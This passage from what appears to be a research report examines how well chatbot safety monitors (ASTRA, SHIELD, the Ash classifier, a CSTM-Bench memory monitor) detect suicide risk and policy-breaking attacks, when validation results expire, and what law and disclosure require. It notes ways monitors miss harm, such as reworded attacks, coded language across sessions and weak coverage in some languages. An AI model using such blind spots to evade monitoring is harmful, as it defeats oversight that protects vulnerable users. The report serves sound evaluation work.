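The next table applies the checklist to ASTRA by Szoke and colleagues, SHIELD by Ben-Zion and colleagues, the Ash classifier in *Beyond Simulations*, and the bounded-memory monitor that Azarafrooz tested on the reworded attacks in CSTM-Bench.

| Item | ASTRA | SHIELD | Ash classifier | CSTM-Bench memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation | One message and reply | Session | History of sessions |
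| Harm | Eight behaviours by user or chatbot | Five behaviours by the chatbot | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-injury | Attack that breaks the agent's policy |
| Labels | Two raters and an adjudicator | One clinician | Two psychologists and an adjudicator | Set by the benchmark's design |
| Harmful cases | 13 to 25 per behaviour | 64 | 6 in a random sample, plus 80 known misses | 26 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 68% to 100%, with an interval for each behaviour | 59% (47% to 71%) | Not reported | 73% (52% to 88%) |
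| False positives, ordinary cases | 0% to 2%, all harmless cases together | 5%, all harmless cases together | Not reported | 0 of 14 |
| False positives, confusable cases | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Not reported | 3 of 14 |
| Base rate in real use | Not reported | Not reported | About 1%, from the random sample | Not reported |
| Unflagged cases | All labelled | All labelled | 600 random sessions | All labelled |
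| Time to detection | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Checks whether the alarm precedes the harmful act |
| Version | Dated model, prompt on request | Named model, public prompt | Design described, code private | Named model, public data |

Ash's classifier is the only one of the four that monitors real users and the only one with no published sensitivity. The team could narrow the plausible range considerably by having clinicians read, say, 100 of the 456 sessions that both the classifier and the judge flagged.

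The methods sections for ASTRA and SHIELD do not state whether the people labelling the cases could see the monitor's verdicts. Under STARD, a report should state this because a labeller who knows the verdict may be swayed by it. Azarafrooz is unusually clear that a CSTM-Bench score does not support claims about rates on real traffic or about kinds of threat that the benchmark leaves out.

### What makes a result expire?

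A validation result applies to one combination of monitor, chatbot, users and settings, and a change to any of them can put it out of date.

Changes to the monitor are the most obvious reason for a validation report to expire. SHIELD's sensitivity halved when its prompt gave no definitions, and ASTRA's sensitivity to rude replies fell, perhaps by chance, after an edit to an unrelated part of its prompt. The supplier can also replace the underlying model. Szoke and colleagues recorded the date of the model they used but warn that their results may not replicate exactly even with that model.

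A new version of the chatbot can lower an unchanged monitor's sensitivity, because the new version may misbehave in ways that are harder to spot. SHIELD caught a larger share of bad replies from some chatbots than from others. That difference could be chance, but an operator who switched chatbots could not assume that the sensitivity measured with the old one still held. A monitor that reads only users' messages, like Ash's classifier, is less affected.

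New users bring different slang, languages and rates of harm. If the university opened its chatbot to secondary-school pupils, the share of alarms that were correct could change even if the monitor's sensitivity and specificity did not.

A new memory feature is easier to overlook. Suppose a student tells the chatbot in March that she calls her plan for an overdose "the trip". In April she writes that she has packed for the trip. The chatbot can now use earlier sessions, so it interprets this correctly, but the monitor reads only the April session and classifies it as holiday plans. The original test result no longer applies, because each session in that test contained all the information the chatbot had. The university would have to give the monitor the same memories and test it again on linked sessions.

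Results also become outdated when the operator changes nothing, because users' language changes and attackers learn what works. A report should therefore give a date for the next test and list the changes that would trigger one sooner.

### How to test a changed monitor

A fixed set of labelled cases can show whether an update has made the monitor worse. Suppose the old version of the university's monitor catches 180 of 200 harmful cases and the new version catches 176. The new version misses 10 that the old one caught and catches 6 that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 45% of the time.

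That doesn't show the new version is as good as the old one. The 95% interval for the change runs from a gain of about 2 percentage points to a loss of about 6. If the university had decided beforehand to accept a loss of at most 5 points, the new version would fail. With twice as many cases and the same pattern of results, the largest plausible loss would be just under 5 points, and the new version would pass. The set should also include both ordinary harmless cases and harmless cases that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, because an update can raise sensitivity by flagging more of everything.

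Part of the set should stay hidden from the people who write the monitor's prompt. If they adjust the prompt until it handles all 200 cases, the set no longer shows how the monitor performs on new ones. Publishing the cases creates a similar risk, because future models may be trained on them. Ben-Zion and colleagues kept their test conversations out of their public code for that reason, although their paper also describes the benchmark as openly available.

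An operator can also use old labels to check a new threshold, as the Ash team did for the stricter rule it adopted after September. The revised paper reports that at least three of the judge's four runs had flagged each of September's three failures, so the stricter rule would still have caught them. It also reports no failures among 318 September sessions flagged only once or twice. But clinicians read only 276 sessions from that month, so they can't have read all 318.

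A fixed set contains old conversations, so the operator also needs fresh ones. For an update to the monitor, the university can run both versions on the same live traffic for a few weeks and have counsellors read every session that either version flags. Suppose the old version finds 120 harmful sessions and the new one finds 108. Let *H* be the unknown total number of harmful sessions. Then

new sensitivity / old sensitivity = (108/*H*) / (120/*H*) = 0.90

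*H* cancels out, so the university learns that the new version finds 10% fewer harmful sessions in this traffic without reading any session that both versions passed. To learn either version's actual sensitivity, it still has to sample the unflagged sessions. It also has to label new conversations when the chatbot or the group of users changes, because the old labels describe different conversations.

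A sudden change in the share of sessions flagged is a warning sign that is easy to check for between tests. But the share can stay steady while the monitor gets worse. If true alarms fell from 120 to 60 while false alarms rose from 395 to 455, the total would stay at 515.

### What developers disclose

Large developers have published more about how widely they use monitors and how often the monitors raise flags than about how much the monitors miss. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed the coverage of its GPT-6 Astra monitoring, and Anthropic disclosed the share of live traffic that its newer classifiers flag, but neither figure measures sensitivity. Anthropic's count of the serious vulnerabilities that paid attackers found is evidence about misses, but nobody can convert it into the share of real harmful requests that get through, because paid attackers try many variations of the same attack.

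Some health companies have published more. Verily and Sword Health both reported their monitors' sensitivity with uncertainty intervals, but they measured it on test material rather than traffic from a deployed product.

Other studies of deployed chatbots measure no error rates. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed people who used Clare, a mental-health chatbot that talks by voice and text, for up to eight weeks in 2023 and 2024. An automated system handled signs of suicide risk, with no clinician watching in real time. The paper states that the team did not formally evaluate safety measures such as false-positive and false-negative rates. Two researchers reviewed anonymised transcripts twice a week, partly to look for failures to detect risk. If they had recorded how they chose the transcripts and how many failures they found,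 they could have estimated a miss rate with little extra work.

### What the law requires

As of October 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's companion chatbot law requires a company to measure its monitor's sensitivity.

The AI Act's "post-market monitoring" is much broader than running an external monitor. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after release, throughout its lifetime. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Publishing sensitivity figures could partly meet these duties, but neither article sets a minimum sensitivity or requires an estimate of missed cases. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and most companion chatbots are not high-risk, though a therapy chatbot could be if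 it is a medical device that needs independent assessment.

California's law SB 243 requires companies to report every year from July 2027 to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports online (State of California, *CA SB243*). Each report must state how many times the company referred users to a crisis service (State of California, *California § 22603*, 2025). Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, a law firm's summary, also lists the company's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing the chatbot from engaging with users about suicide. Companies must also publish their protocols and keep personal information out of the reports (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

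The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. The monitor with SHIELD's error rates raised 5,162 alerts to find 89 harmful sessions. If each alert led to a referral, the company would report 5,162 referrals. With a monitor that found the same 89 sessions but raised only 100 false alarms, the company would report 189, and a reader might wrongly conclude that this monitor protected fewer people.

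SB 243 also requires companies to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. A court might decide that an untested monitor doesn't qualify. But the law offers no guidance on which methods are suitable, as Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out, so a company can't tell how accurate its monitor has to be.

US guidance on medical devices comes closest to asking for measured sensitivity. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on devices that contain AI. It recommends that manufacturers submit performance results with confidence intervals and plan how to monitor performance after launch. The draft is not binding, is not specific to generative AI, and doesn't apply to chatbots that the FDA does not regulate as devices.

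Separate FDA guidance addresses expiry. A manufacturer can describe future updates in advance, along with the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. An operator could voluntarily adopt the same kind of plan for edits to its monitor's prompt.

### Should companies publish miss rates?

Published miss rates would help schools, parents and regulators choose between products, and would give companies a reason to improve. Ben-Zion and colleagues argue that secrecy about commercial safety systems limits users' trust and makes regulation harder. A count of flags can't replace a miss rate, because flagging harmless people also raises the count.

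One objection is that attackers would learn where a monitor is weak. If a company announced that its monitor caught 95% of harmful requests in English but 40% in Welsh, attackers would write in Welsh. An overall figure, such as one missed request in five, is much less useful to them because it doesn't show which requests the monitor misses. The objection is also weaker for monitors that detect suicide risk, because most people in distress are not trying to evade them.

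Misleading comparisons are a more serious problem, because the company that looks hardest for misses will find the most. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 sessions and identical monitors that catch 120 harmful sessions and miss 30. The first reads 600 random unflagged sessions. It has an 83% chance of finding no misses and so reporting a sensitivity of 100%. The second reads 20,000, finds six misses, and correctly reports about 80%. A customer comparing the two figures would choose the company that had checked less. If both had to publish intervals, the customer could see that the first company's ran from 16% to 100% because it had read so few sessions.

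Companies may also fear lawsuits. SB 243 lets people sue if a company's failure to comply injures them, and a plaintiff could use the company's own miss rate as evidence that its protocol was inadequate. A company that never measured its misses would have no such record. A legal duty to measure them would remove this advantage of not measuring, but a voluntary standard would not.

Most of these objections concern the details rather than the monitor's overall sensitivity. A company could publish that figure with its uncertainty interval, the definition of harm and the number of unflagged sessions that people read. It could show the missed cases and the breakdown by type of attack only to regulators or independent auditors. For mental-health monitors, the breakdown by age and language should probably be public too, since a parent needs to know whether the monitor works for a 14-year-old who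 writes in Spanish.
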